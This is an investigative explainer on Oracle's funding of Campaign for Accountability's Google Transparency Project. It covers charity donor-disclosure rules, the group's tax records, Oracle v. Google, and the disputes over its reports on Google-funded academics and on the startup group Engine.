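# Oracle's funding of Campaign for Accountability and the dispute over the group's donors

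## The watchdog, the two companies and the rules on naming donors

Campaign for Accountability (CfA) is a nonprofit watchdog group in Washington, D.C., that investigates politicians, companies and other nonprofits. In April 2016 it launched the Google Transparency Project (GTP) to study Google's influence over government, and declined to name the donors who paid for it. That August Oracle, a business-software company that was fighting Google in court over billions of dollars, confirmed that it was one of them, as Roberts reported in *Oracle Is Funding a New Anti-Google Group* (2016). Since then, people have often conflated three questions: who paid for the research, whether anyone disclosed the payment, and whether the research was right. These questions need separate answers, because a rival can pay for accurate research and a charity can legally keep its donors private.

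### Campaign for Accountability

Anne Weismann and Louis Mayberg founded CfA in May 2015. Both came from Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), an older watchdog group that Mayberg had founded and chaired. Weismann became CfA's first executive director. She testified to a House committee that June, drawing on her ten years as CREW's chief counsel (Weismann, 2015, *Statement of Anne L. Weismann*).

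The group began with a lawsuit about disclosure. Campaign for Accountability's *New Lawsuit Demands SEC Issue Rule Requiring Corporations Disclose Political Donations* (2015) announced a case against the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that regulates public companies, on behalf of Steve Silberstein, who had unsuccessfully petitioned the agency for such a rule. Weismann complained that the government was doing nothing about "dark money", meaning political spending from hidden sources. A federal judge dismissed the case in January 2016. Critics of CfA's own secrecy could fairly cite this history, but the parallel is inexact because Silberstein wanted companies to report their political activities to shareholders, which differs from a charity naming its donors.

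Campaign for Accountability worked on many subjects besides Google. By its own account, it filed complaints in 2015 and 2016 over Senator Bob Corker's hedge fund holdings, went to court in 2017 to unseal the divorce records of Andrew Puzder, President Trump's nominee for labor secretary, and collected customers' complaints about companies selling rooftop solar panels. It also ran projects on anti-abortion groups and the asset manager BlackRock. InfluenceWatch, a website of the conservative Capital Research Center, describes the organization as a left-wing group that typically targets conservatives. The Google work doesn't fit that description well, because its first reports were about a Democratic White House.

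CfA was pursuing hidden industry influence on research well before its 2017 report on academics with ties to Google money. In 2015 it asked Kennesaw State University, a public university in Georgia, for a professor's correspondence with Hilary Miller, a lawyer for the payday lending industry. An industry-linked foundation sued to block the release. After more than three years the Supreme Court of Georgia sided with CfA, and the group reported that the emails showed Miller managing the professor's paper from abstract to publication.

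### The first reports on Google

The Intercept (2016) published the project's data on April 22, 2016, in a long article with interactive charts that it had prepared with CfA. Campaign for Accountability (2016) launched the project on April 26 with two datasets and said that its researchers had spent much of the past year on them. If so, the Google research was nearly as old as CfA.

For one dataset, researchers matched names in the White House visitor logs published by the Obama administration against lists of Google employees. According to the Tech Transparency Project (the name GTP took in 2020, when it widened its work to other large technology companies), they left out tours and state dinners and generally kept only meetings of 15 people or fewer. They counted 427 meetings between January 2009 and October 2015, more than one a week. The project's *Google's White House Meetings* divides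 these into 363 meetings involving Google employees and 64, about 15 percent, involving employees of companies that belonged solely to Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman. Most of those 64 involved Civis Analytics, a data firm that helped repair the HealthCare.gov website. The logs don't record what the meetings were about, so the researchers inferred the likely topics, mostly from the jobs of the people present.

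The other dataset tracked people who moved between Google and government, the so-called revolving door. The Tech Transparency Project's *Google's US Revolving Door* counts 258 moves by 251 people. Analysts searched online profiles for "Google" alongside terms such as "White House" or "Congress", added records from OpenSecrets, a campaign-finance database, and checked job dates where they could. They defined both sides broadly, counting political campaigns and advisory board seats as government, and Schmidt's companies and several outside law and lobbying firms as Google. The report includes Julie Brill, for example, because she left the Federal Trade Commission for a law firm that had represented Google. The project published these definitions, warned that the tally was incomplete and asked readers to report errors.

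A third launch report, the Tech Transparency Project's *Google's Access in Perspective*, compared how often the top lobbyists of the 50 biggest lobbying spenders met White House officials. Johanna Shelton, Google's director of public policy, had met them 128 times, and the next most frequent visitor 75 times. According to the report, Shelton went more often than her counterparts at Comcast, Facebook, Amazon, Oracle and Verizon combined. Oracle was therefore a benchmark for Google's access in the launch, almost four months before the public learned that it was also a contributor.

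The Wall Street Journal had already counted roughly 230 White House meetings a year earlier, as Fortune (2015) reported. Google replied at the time that the meetings dealt with matters such as patent reform and science education, and that Microsoft's people had visited more often than its own. Vijayan (2016) repeated that reply when covering the launch in *Consumer Watchdog Project to Track Google’s Dealings With U.S*. The Intercept noted that Google had not explained how it counted. The Intercept found no evidence of a quid pro quo, but argued that a government so dependent on one company's help might struggle to regulate it.

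Other outlets that reported the numbers tended to drop the qualifications. The headline of The Next Web's *Report shows Google has given 197 former US government employees jobs* (2016) treated campaign staff as government employees and hires by outside firms as hires by Google. Kampis (2016), in *Visitor logs show Google's unrivaled White House access*, merged two separate comparisons and reported GTP's count of 124 visits for the cable and telecom industry as a total that included Facebook, Amazon and Oracle. After GTP published a further count of 80 moves between Google and European governments, the Independent columnist Whittam Smith (2016) presented the project's existence in *Google's dangerously close relationship with our decision-making politicians needs to be challenged* as a measure of how worried people were about Google. Readers who knew that a rival was partly funding the project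 might have concluded otherwise.

The day after the launch, Roberts (2016), in *Who’s Behind This Shadow Group Attacking Google?*, named Oracle as a plausible backer and got no reply from its press office. Oracle confirmed its funding in August, but later coverage of the data did not always mention it. In December, a Reuters story in Fortune, *Google Is Beefing Up Its Conservative Hires as Trump Administration Approaches* (2016), cited the figure of more than 250 people and called CfA "a watchdog group" without mentioning Oracle's funding.

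### Oracle v. Google

Oracle acquired Sun Microsystems in 2010, and with it Java, a widely used programming language and platform. It sued Google the same year. Java comes with a large library of ready-made functions. A programmer who wants the larger of two numbers, for example, can call the function "max" instead of writing the code for it. The library's application programming interface (API) is the system of names and rules for making such calls. As the Congressional Research Service explained in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the case depended on a distinction between "declaring code", which gives each function its name and its place in the library, and "implementing code", which does the actual work. For Android, its phone operating system, Google copied the declaring code of 37 of Java's 166 packages, about 11,500 lines, and wrote the implementing code itself. This let developers who knew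 Java write Android apps using familiar commands.

In 2012, a jury found that Google had infringed Oracle's copyright but could not agree on whether the copying was fair use, which permits limited copying without the owner's consent. The trial judge, William Alsup, then ruled that copyright did not cover the declaring code. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2014 and sent the case back for a second trial on fair use.

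That trial began within two weeks of GTP's launch. Fortune (2016) reported that jury selection started on May 9, 2016, lawyers made their opening arguments the next day, and the jury found unanimously for Google on May 26. Oracle had been seeking more than $9 billion. In June Alsup wrote that the jury could reasonably have reached its verdict, and Fortune (2016) described his ruling as a boost for Google ahead of a further appeal. When Oracle confirmed its support for GTP in August, it had lost at trial and was still trying to revive the case.

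The litigation continued for four years after the Obama administration ended. In March 2018 the appeals court again reversed the outcome, holding that Google's use was not fair. In November 2019 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, according to Ballotpedia's *Google LLC v. Oracle America Inc*, and on April 5, 2021, it ruled 6–2 for Google. The majority found that the copying was fair use and did not decide whether copyright protects declaring code.

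Although the lawsuit gave Oracle an obvious reason to wish Google ill, this research was more likely to help Oracle through policy than in court. Counts of White House visits had no bearing on whether Android's use of Java was fair, and CfA said it had started its work long before the second trial. Michael Cusumano, an MIT professor who studies the technology industry, argued in *Is Google Too Close to Government?*, a 2016 newspaper report reprinted by Government Technology, that officials who know someone is tracking Google's influence may hesitate before adopting policies that favor the company. That hesitation would benefit all of Google's competitors. It may be why Oracle contributed, but it doesn't show that Oracle directed the work.

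### How a charity's donors can stay unnamed

CfA is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Charities of this kind generally file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and list large donors on an attachment called Schedule B. The tax code makes most of the return public but, as the Journal of Accountancy noted, bars the IRS from disclosing contributors' names and addresses, except those of donors to private foundations. Political organizations must also name their donors publicly. Donors whom a group lists in its original application for tax exemption become public too, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*.

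The same arrangement applied when CfA began. In June 2015, the law firm Adler & Colvin (2015) advised that the IRS had to black out donors' names before releasing a return, and that a charity could do the same on its own copies. Regulations issued in May 2020 ended the requirement for some other kinds of nonprofit, such as trade associations, to report donors' names to the IRS, but Inside Political Law (2020) noted that charities still must.

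The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) set out the current rules. A charity must generally list everyone who gave $5,000 or more in the year. A charity with broad public support lists only donors who gave more than 2 percent of its total contributions, if that is above $5,000. In the agency's example, a charity that raised $700,000 lists only donors of more than $14,000. The public may see the amounts unless they would clearly identify the donor. Payments for services do not count as contributions, so a company that bought research under a contract would not appear on Schedule B.

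A gift becomes even harder to trace when it passes through another organization. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity houses a project that has no legal existence of its own, receives its donations and files its taxes. CfA started out this way, and when a newspaper gave it $1 in 2016, the tax receipt came from a charity called the New Venture Fund. A sponsored project files no Form 990, and its income appears only as part of the sponsor's total. A sponsor that qualifies for the 2 percent threshold and raises $100 million in a year has to list only donors of more than $2 million, so a company could give one small project several hundred thousand dollars without appearing even on the confidential copy.

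Donor-advised funds also hide the donor's identity. The IRS defines such a fund as an account at a charity, called the sponsoring organization, which takes legal control of the money once the donor contributes it. The donor keeps only the right to advise on where it goes. When the sponsoring organization makes a grant to a watchdog group, the group's records list that organization as the contributor. The sponsoring organization's public return can show the grant, but not who recommended it.

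Some states have also asked charities for lists of their donors. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that California had violated the First Amendment by requiring charities to give the state's attorney general their unredacted Schedule B. The decision did not change the federal requirement to name large donors to the IRS.

The company's own records reveal little more to the public. Corporate tax returns are confidential, and no general federal rule requires a company to publish its gifts to charities. If a company gives through its own foundation, the foundation's public return lists the grants, but a direct gift may leave no public record naming both the company and the charity. Oracle's support for GTP became public because a reporter followed up a tip and an Oracle executive chose to answer.

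## What the parties' statements and the tax records show about who paid

Oracle had not answered earlier, in April 2016, when Roberts was trying to identify GTP's sponsor. Microsoft was the obvious suspect because it had previously paid for attacks on Google. But a Microsoft spokesperson told him by phone that the company was not a donor, and it had announced a truce with Google the week before. Roberts also wondered about big news publishers, which had been urging regulators to investigate Google.

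### The one-dollar donation

The San Jose Mercury News gave CfA $1 and got a tax receipt from the New Venture Fund. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation both supported that fund heavily, so the newspaper's technology blog, SiliconBeat, suggested in July that their money might be paying for the research on Google.

CfA disputed this. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Correction* (2016), Daniel Stevens, then CfA's deputy director, said the group belonged to a different charity, the Hopewell Fund. Lee Bodner, the New Venture Fund's president, said his organization had created Hopewell the year before and shared staff with it, but that Hopewell ran its own projects with different donors. Both men said neither foundation had given to Hopewell. Stevens blamed the receipt on a mistake by Arabella Advisors, a consulting firm that worked with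 both funds and did administrative work for CfA.

The newspaper later published a different account in the article that Government Technology reprinted. The New Venture Fund's president admitted there that his fund had run CfA and said that it was spinning the group off into Hopewell. The Capital Research Center also writes that CfA moved to Hopewell in 2016, although its own website, InfluenceWatch, describes CfA as a Hopewell project from the start. Most likely, CfA began under the New Venture Fund and was changing sponsors when the dollar arrived, in which case the receipt was at worst slightly out of date.

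The dispute provides little evidence of who paid for the Google research, because a sponsor's name identifies the charity that received the donations, not the donors. The Hewlett Foundation said that none of its money went to the project. A Gates Foundation spokeswoman did not answer the newspaper's question about whether the foundation knew of the fund's work on Google. Even if some of the foundations' money reached CfA, that would not show that either had chosen to support GTP. The newspaper also noted that one of Hopewell's three directors appeared to be a technologist from Obama's campaigns, and that Eric Schmidt, Google's chairman, was reportedly the main investor in the man's current venture. Connections like these are not evidence of funding, since they would also suggest that Schmidt paid for research on his own company.

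### Oracle's email

On August 19, 2016, Roberts published an email from Ken Glueck, a senior vice president at Oracle. "Oracle is absolutely a contributor (one of many) to the Transparency Project," Glueck wrote. He added that this was important for the public to know, and that the material was accurate and came entirely from public records. The newspaper took him to mean that Oracle wanted people to know about its support. He may instead have meant that people should know about the research, which would fit better with Oracle's silence in April.

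The email is strong evidence that Oracle contributed, since a company has little reason to invent a secret payment to critics of a company it was fighting in court. But Glueck did not give an amount or a date, or say whether Oracle influenced the research. His phrase "one of many" is also impossible to check without a list of the other donors.

The missing date matters because money given before the launch would have helped start the project, while money given that summer would have supported research CfA had already begun. Nick Heer later tried to find out when Oracle gave the money but failed, as he reports in *My ‘Not a Shadowy Nonprofit Group’ T-Shirt Has People Asking Questions*, a Pixel Envy blog post from about 2022.

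Nobody else acknowledged funding CfA. Microsoft denied for a second time that it had contributed, and AT&T and Yelp, which had their own disputes with Google, also denied any involvement. Stevens declined to name CfA's other donors or explain why it kept them private. Oracle declined to comment when the newspaper contacted it after the Fortune story.

### The statements of 2017

In July 2017, CfA published its report on academics with ties to Google money. The Wall Street Journal, in an article that Fox Business carried as *Paying Professors*, wrote that CfA "receives funds from Google's rivals, including Oracle Corp". This went further than Glueck's statement, because it was in the present tense and referred to several rivals, but the Journal did not say how it knew. Google also told the trade magazine Press Gazette that "competitors" funded CfA, but its blog post *Responding to the “Campaign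 for Accountability” report on academic research* called Oracle the only funder publicly known. Other rivals may also have funded CfA, but neither the Journal nor Google named any besides Oracle.

An Oracle spokesperson said the company had "absolutely nothing to do with" the new report, according to *Google Reportedly Paid Professors For Favorable Policy Papers* (Vanian, 2017). This is compatible with Glueck's email, since a donor can support a project without ordering or seeing a particular piece of work. The denial also leaves open whether Oracle was still giving money.

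Stevens, by then CfA's executive director, came closest to defending the secrecy when Press Gazette asked him who paid. "We think our work speaks for itself," he replied, according to Ponsford's *Transparency Project declines to reveal who funded its research into Google grants*. He pointed out that the project had published its underlying data, along with more than 40,000 pages of emails between Google and government officials, and that the Journal had done its own analysis of the data on academics.

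His reply is a reasonable defense of the research, because anyone can check a published count against its data, but it doesn't address the funding. Checking every meeting in a spreadsheet wouldn't show a reader why the researchers chose to study Google rather than another company. CfA itself treated funding as relevant when it studied other groups. In 2017 it criticized the Energy and Policy Institute, which investigates fossil fuel and utility companies, for being "opaque about its own funders", and complained that reporters cited the institute without questioning its affiliations.

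CfA neither confirmed nor denied Oracle's support in any of these exchanges. Heer wrote in Pixel Envy that TTP had not acknowledged it either. He cited CfA's work on Engine, a lobbying group for startups that CfA accused of quietly advancing Google's interests. CfA suggested that Engine's brief supporting Google in Oracle v. Google might be improper, but did not mention that Oracle had reportedly funded CfA's own project. Readers of CfA's article would have needed to know about the Fortune story to see that both groups had ties to a party in the case.

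### CfA's own tax returns

CfA gained independent tax status in May 2017, according to InfluenceWatch, and began filing its own returns that year. It therefore has no return for 2015 or 2016, when its researchers built and launched GTP and Oracle confirmed its support. Any money Oracle had given by then would have gone through a sponsor.

CfA received $994,811 in contributions in 2017 and $1,270,480 in 2018, according to Siviq's *Campaign for Accountability Inc*, a copy of the data in the 2018 return. Almost half of the 2018 total was a single gift of publicly traded stock worth $589,590. The return identifies neither the donor nor the company whose shares they were. It lists Fusion GPS, a Washington research firm, as CfA's highest-paid contractor, with earnings of $138,684.

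One part of the return gives an idea of how many donors CfA depended on. Schedule A tests whether a charity has broad public support, and the test counts each donor's gifts only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support. For CfA that limit was about $45,300 over the two years. Everything above the limit goes into a separate figure for large donors, which came to $2,044,705 of the $2,265,291 that CfA had raised. The remaining $220,586 includes the first $45,300 from each large donor, so there cannot have been more than four of them. In other words, at most four donors gave over 90 percent of CfA's money in 2017 and 2018. (CfA didn't have to pass the test yet, because it was in its first five years.)

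One of the four was probably the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME), a public workers' union that reported giving $90,000 in 2017 and $50,000 in 2018. That leaves at most three donors for about $2 million. The form's large-donor figure excludes gifts from other publicly supported charities, so these donors were probably individuals, private foundations or companies. Oracle could have been among them, but nothing in the return indicates that it was. Glueck's description of Oracle as "one of many" does not fit CfA's finances in these years, though he was speaking about one project in 2016, when CfA still had a sponsor.

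### Tracing the money from the other end

Charities and foundations must list the grants they make on their tax returns, so Heer searched their 2019 and 2020 returns for CfA's name. This method can't find gifts from companies or individuals, but it can show how much of CfA's funding could have come from them.

CfA reported $1,227,610 in contributions for 2019, and Pixel Envy traced $1,199,154 of it to three funders. The Susan Thompson Buffett Foundation, one of Warren Buffett's charities, gave $614,154, the New Venture Fund gave $510,000, and AFSCME gave $75,000. If these grants cover the same period as CfA's total, all other donors together gave $28,456, so Oracle can hardly have been a major direct donor to CfA that year.

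The dates in these records may not match. Grantable's *Campaign for Accountability Inc*, a profile compiled from funders' tax filings, places AFSCME's $75,000 in 2020, which would raise the unexplained amount for 2019 to $103,456. Funders' fiscal years often differ from CfA's calendar year. CfA also uses accrual accounting, under which a charity can record a grant when the funder promises it, while the funder may record it on payment. The New Venture Fund raises its money from other donors, so a company could have supplied part of the $510,000 without appearing on any public return.

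The evidence for 2020 is less complete. Contributions to CfA doubled to $2,500,278 in the year that GTP became TTP, although Heer noted that it was also an election year and that CfA had many other projects. CfA disclosed in a filing with the state of Hawaii that about 75 percent of its funding came from five donors, each giving at least 10 percent of its revenue, or roughly $260,000. Heer identified two of them as the New Venture Fund, which gave $400,000, and the Buffett foundation, which gave $399,312.

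A third donor was probably Fidelity Charitable, a very large sponsor of donor-advised funds. It gave CfA $400,300 in a fiscal year that ended in June 2020, so the grant could belong to CfA's 2019 or 2020 accounts. The later year is more likely, because adding the grant to the three that Heer had already found for 2019 would exceed CfA's total for that year by about $372,000.

The other two large donors remain unknown, as does whoever recommended Fidelity's grant. If the Hawaii figures are right and Fidelity was the third, the other two together gave roughly $750,000. Heer wrote to three donors that TTP had named publicly, but neither they nor CfA responded. He doubted that technology companies were the source of the missing money and stressed that he had seen no evidence of impropriety. His doubt rested on his judgment of people's likely motives, and the records he had found could not confirm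 it.

The table extends the comparison to 2024, showing Siviq's figures for CfA's total revenue alongside the grants that Heer or Grantable matched to a named funder. Heer's figures for 2020 include the Fidelity grant and $100,000 from the Open Society Foundations, the philanthropy George Soros founded.

| Year | CfA's revenue | Matched to a named funder | Share | Compiled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
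| 2019 | $1,245,810 | $1,199,154 | 96% | Pixel Envy |
| 2020 | $2,607,848 | $1,299,612 | 50% | Pixel Envy |
| 2021 | $2,593,115 | $990,000 | 38% | Grantable |
| 2022 | $2,667,167 | $950,000 | 36% | Grantable |
| 2023 | $2,783,418 | $325,000 | 12% | Grantable |
| 2024 | $2,818,328 | $1,180,000 | 42% | Grantable |

Grantable's list is incomplete, so the lower shares after 2019 do not show that companies were giving more. The list omits the Fidelity grant that Heer found and does not cover gifts from individuals. Impala's *CAMPAIGN FOR ACCOUNTABILITY INC*, a profile in another database of nonprofits, includes Fidelity's charity among CfA's funders for 2024 and puts the largest grant of that year at more than $1 million, without naming the donor. The largest 2024 grant on Grantable's list is $300,000, so the list is missing at least one grant of more than $1 million.

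### The donors TTP names and its rule on corporate money

CfA as a whole still doesn't publish its donors. Campaign for Accountability's *Our Mission* names none, although it lists "shadowy nonprofit groups" among the forces that harm Americans. TTP has become more open about its funding than GTP was. Tech Transparency Project's *About Us* names seven supporters: Omidyar Network, the Bohemian Foundation, the Kapor Center, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Skoll Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and David Magerman, formerly of the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies.

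Funders' tax filings support much of this list. Grantable shows grants specifically for TTP of $550,000 from Omidyar Network's charitable fund in 2021 and 2022, $150,000 from the Mitchell Kapor Foundation in 2022, and $600,000 from two Open Society entities between 2020 and 2024. Open Society also made a $250,000 grant for work on disinformation aimed at migrants in Mexico. The Craig Newmark Foundation gave $275,000 for general purposes, and the Skoll Fund gave $200,000 for "civil participation". The Bohemian Foundation and Magerman do not appear in the database.

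TTP introduces the seven names on its list with "including", so the list is not complete. It leaves out the New Venture Fund, which TTP credited in 2020 and which gave CfA another $600,000 in 2022 and 2023. It also leaves out Reset Tech, which gave $300,000 in 2024 for research and investigations. Those grants may have paid for CfA's other work.

TTP also states that it "does not accept any donations from corporations", to protect its independence. The rule covers TTP but not CfA's other projects, and it does not address company money that arrives through a donor-advised fund or another charity. The rule was in place by the time Heer wrote, but TTP does not say when it adopted the rule or mention that Oracle once contributed.

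## Google's charge and the checks made on the research

Google responded to CfA's report on academics on July 11, 2017, the day it came out. Leslie Miller, the company's director of public policy, called the report "highly misleading" because it linked Google to work supported by any organization the company belonged to or had ever funded. Google added that many academics named in the report had heavily criticized the company, and gave examples involving antitrust, net neutrality and privacy. Miller also accused CfA of hiding its corporate funders, and Oracle of running a lobbying campaign against Google.

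These are charges of error, hypocrisy and bias, and each needs different evidence. Anyone can check for error by comparing the database with the papers and the funding records. Checking for hypocrisy means comparing what CfA discloses with what it asks of others. Bias is harder to establish. The published work may reveal one-sided choices of subject or method, but showing that Oracle was behind them would take evidence of contact between the company and the researchers, such as emails or a grant agreement.

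Stevens replied for CfA the same day without mentioning its donors. In a statement from Campaign for Accountability (2017), he accused Google of "academic astroturfing", meaning sponsored advocacy that passes for independent scholarship, and compared it to the oil and tobacco industries. He said GTP had documented more than 325 papers "paid for by the company". That overstated his own report, which described the papers as "in some way funded" by Google and traced almost half of them to money given to institutions or groups.

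### How CfA built its list of 329 papers

The Google Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc* covers papers on public policy published between 2005 and 2017. The researchers started with conference programs and the résumés of authors with known ties to Google, then searched Google Scholar. They took names from Google's published lists of award recipients and looked for their papers on subjects such as antitrust or copyright that came out after the year of the author's first award. They also searched for acknowledgments such as "grant from Google" and for other policy papers by authors they had already found. An analyst checked each result for the author's identity, the paper's relevance and any acknowledgment of Google's support.

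CfA could therefore count a paper as directly funded because Google had paid its author for something else years earlier. CfA defended this by arguing that an author who has taken Google's money for five papers on a subject could be influenced when writing a sixth. That is a fair reason to want disclosure, but it doesn't mean Google paid for the sixth paper.

The searches also affected the disclosure rate, because a search for acknowledgments finds only papers that disclose their funding, while a search by name also finds papers that don't. The rate applies only to CfA's list, which the group said was not comprehensive, and not to all the policy research that Google has supported.

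CfA summarized its results in a table:

| | Indirect funding | Direct funding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding not acknowledged | 131 | 85 | 216 |
| Funding acknowledged | 19 | 94 | 113 |
| Total | 150 | 179 | 329 |

The text of the original PDF has 29 where this table has 19, but only 19 fits both the row and column totals. CfA made a more important mistake when it wrote that authors failed to disclose funding "even when they were directly funded by Google" in 26 percent of cases. The 85 papers in question are 26 percent of all 329 papers but 47 percent of the 179 with direct funding, and most readers would expect the sentence to give the second figure. The mistake made the academics look better than CfA's own data did, so it was probably carelessness rather than an attempt to exaggerate. A later web version, the Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc* (2017), counts 330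 papers and repeats the 26 percent.

The report's main finding was that authors had not disclosed Google's funding in 66 percent of cases. That figure depends heavily on the indirectly funded papers. Authors did not acknowledge the funding in 87 percent of those, but they did acknowledge Google in a small majority of the directly funded papers.

Some of CfA's broader conclusions went beyond what its data showed. It noted that papers on antitrust peaked in 2012, when American and European regulators were investigating Google, and treated the timing as suspicious. But scholars without Google funding also tend to write about companies under investigation, and CfA didn't count their papers for comparison. CfA had better evidence from letters and testimony. For example, Eric Schmidt quoted the antitrust lawyer David Balto in written answers to Congress without saying that Google had paid for Balto's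 study.

CfA also claimed that Google-funded authors had created an "echo chamber" by citing one another, and that this was the main reason for the papers' reach. CfA's own figures suggest otherwise, since only 119 of the more than 4,700 articles that cited papers on the list were on the list themselves. CfA also said that the overwhelming majority of the papers tended to support Google, but it didn't describe any method for classifying their conclusions. Miller replied that many of the authors had criticized the company, but gave no count.

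### What The Wall Street Journal found

The Wall Street Journal analyzed CfA's data for the article that Fox Business carried. It counted roughly 100 policy papers that Google had funded since 2009, most of which mentioned the funding. Another 100 or so were by authors financed by think tanks or university centers that Google and other technology companies supported, and most of those papers did not disclose that financing. The Journal's total was well below CfA's 329. The later starting date may explain part of the gap, but the Journal probably also left out papers whose authors had received Google's money for other work.

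The Journal used CfA's database, so its count tests how CfA classified the papers more than whether the entries were accurate. Reporters gathered the Journal's other evidence independently, using public-records requests to obtain thousands of pages of emails from more than a dozen professors and interviewing people who had worked for Google. A former employee and a former lobbyist said that Google officials in Washington had drawn up wish lists of papers, with working titles and budgets, and then looked for authors. Paul Heald, a law professor at the University of Illinois, had received $18,830 for a paper on copyright that did not mention Google. He called the omission an oversight and said the money had not influenced him.

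The emails also supported one of CfA's main examples. Daniel Sokol, a law professor at the University of Florida, had joked in a 2016 paper that he would be drinking Mai Tais in Hawaii if anyone had sponsored it. He worked part-time for a law firm that represented Google, and he had billed Google $5,000 for each of two online symposiums. He told the Journal he should have disclosed the sponsorship of the symposiums.

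Miller, writing for Google, said the company required the people it funded to disclose its support, but the Journal reported that some of Google's funding letters said only that it would "appreciate" an acknowledgment. The Journal disclosed that its owner, News Corp, had complained to European regulators about Google.

### The academics' objections

Many of the academics objected to the list within days. In *Academics on Google's payroll?*, Bridy and Perzanowski (2017) called the method sloppy and the data "awash in misrepresentations and mistakes". Annemarie Bridy, a law professor at the University of Idaho, was on the list because of an unpaid affiliation with a Stanford center that Google supported. Aaron Perzanowski, of Case Western Reserve University, had written papers with Jason Schultz, whose past employers had received money from Google.

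CfA had already responded to Bridy and Perzanowski on July 14 in the Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update*. It removed Bridy's two papers, but the article she and Perzanowski published ten days later did not mention the removal. It kept Perzanowski's because the database named Schultz, not him, as the funded author. The database was accurate about this, but a casual reader could easily miss the distinction because the whole list was titled "Google Academics Inc."

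The group acknowledged other mistakes. It had marked papers by Dan Pemstein and Nicolo Zingales as not disclosing Google's support, though both papers did, and had included another Zingales paper that predated his Google fellowship. It had also counted James Losey's 2014 fellowship as funding for a 2011 paper. With Bridy's papers, that makes six faulty entries, or about 2 percent of the list. The real error rate could be much higher, because CfA learned of these mistakes from academics who complained. Bridy and Perzanowski wrote that dozens had objected, though some disputed CfA's definitions rather than its facts. Measuring the rate would require checking a random sample.

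The research also had omissions. Paul Ohm, who helped run a privacy center at Georgetown University, pointed out that CfA had missed Google's support for it, and CfA promised to add the center.

In a case unrelated to the count, CfA used Daniel Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan, as one of its leading examples of Google-funded research without proper disclosure, even though its own account showed him putting off Google's offer of money. Crane told the Journal that he had turned the company down. CfA said it had only wanted to show how aggressively Google approached academics, but it had put him under the wrong heading.

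### Whether money to an institution counts

Most of the remaining dispute was about indirect funding. Barbara van Schewick, for example, worked at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, which had received $2 million from Google. Stanford said that the law school's general budget, not the center's resources, paid for her salary, research and travel. CfA replied that a gift to one part of a university leaves more money for the others. It also warned that if only direct payments counted, companies could avoid disclosure by paying an author's employer. It said that emails it had obtained showed Google's policy staff regularly seeking help from academics at Google-funded institutions, including some who had received nothing personally.

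The argument about a loophole is strongest for a small organization with few sponsors, where employees know who pays their salaries, and much weaker for a large university. Many companies give money to Stanford, so by CfA's logic a professor there is funded by all of them, including Google's rivals, and readers learn little from the label about any particular paper. A gift is more likely to influence authors who know about it and could benefit from another. Bridy and Perzanowski agreed that authors should disclose funding when a specific project relies on it, but they objected to treating everything a scholar later wrote as tainted.

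Bridy and Perzanowski also disagreed with CfA about whether to count some class-action settlement money as Google funding. In some class actions, part of the settlement goes to nonprofits or law school clinics, an arrangement known as cy pres. Bridy and Perzanowski emphasized that courts directed this money. CfA said it counted the awards because critics had described them as a way for Google to support friendly groups. The parties to a settlement usually propose the recipients and the judge approves them, so whether an award should count as Google funding depends on how much say Google had in each case.

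Google was inconsistent about indirect funding. It objected when CfA linked it to papers through a trade group, but in the same reply it blamed Oracle for funding research "through proxies" and counted the work of organizations its competitors supported.

### CfA's own standard

In its update, CfA said that authors should disclose current and past funding from companies that stand to benefit from their research, "no matter what the size of the donation". That rule covers Oracle's support for GTP, because Oracle stood to gain from research that damaged Google. The size and date of Oracle's contribution are unknown, but the rule applies regardless of either.

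By its own standard, CfA should have named Oracle in the report on academics, even though Oracle denied any role in it. CfA had called the difference between money for one project and money for another "largely meaningless" to a reader. It had also objected to funding that reached authors through institutions, and any money that Oracle gave before CfA became independent would have passed through a fiscal sponsor.

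Stevens had declined in 2016 to explain why CfA kept its donors secret, according to Fortune (2016), and CfA did not discuss its donors in the update. It could have argued that professors benefit from a university's reputation for independence, while a group that openly campaigns against a company does not. It could also have said that its donors feared retaliation.

The charge of hypocrisy is therefore well founded, although Bridy and Perzanowski overstated one part of it. They complained that CfA had yet to tell the IRS where its money came from, but CfA had gained independent tax status only two months earlier and its first return was not yet due. They also wrote that people should judge privately funded research on its merits, and that principle applies to CfA's accurate findings as much as to the academics' papers.

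### The report on Engine

CfA's failure to disclose Oracle's support mattered more in May 2018, when it wrote about Engine, a startup group involved in Oracle's lawsuit. CfA's *The Lobbyist in the Garage* argued that Engine was little more than a creation of Google. The evidence included a 2011 invitation that described Derek Slater, a Google policy manager, as starting the group and asked guests to reply to another Google employee's work address. Google had disclosed giving money to Engine every year since 2013, but not how much.

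Engine disputed the conclusion but not the funding. According to The Intercept's *An Advocacy Group for Startups Is Funded by Google* (2018), Engine said that Slater had only helped it start and that it also took money from companies such as Apple and Facebook. It cited net neutrality as proof of its independence, because in 2014 it had supported stronger rules than Google would push for. CfA had listed net neutrality among the Google priorities that Engine fought for. The Intercept's reporting supported CfA on another point, finding nothing about mergers or antitrust among Engine's main issues, though many startups worried about both.

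In May 2017, Engine Advocacy, the App Developers Alliance and the software company GitHub filed a joint brief in Oracle's appeal against Google (Engine Advocacy, 2017). CfA mentioned Engine's involvement in the case in its report and suggested that Google might be violating the spirit of court rules when groups it funded filed briefs on issues important to it. The rules require groups to disclose money intended to pay for a brief, and CfA conceded that Google could describe its payments as general support. CfA then quoted a judge in another case who had criticized lawyers for concealing a group's ties to one of the parties.

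Writing in Pixel Envy, Heer criticized a follow-up article for not mentioning Oracle's funding of CfA. CfA's own report doesn't mention it either. CfA also overlooked a closer connection between Engine's brief and Google. One of the lawyers who filed the brief was Mark Lemley, a Stanford professor who had represented Google and whose disclosures CfA had criticized the year before.

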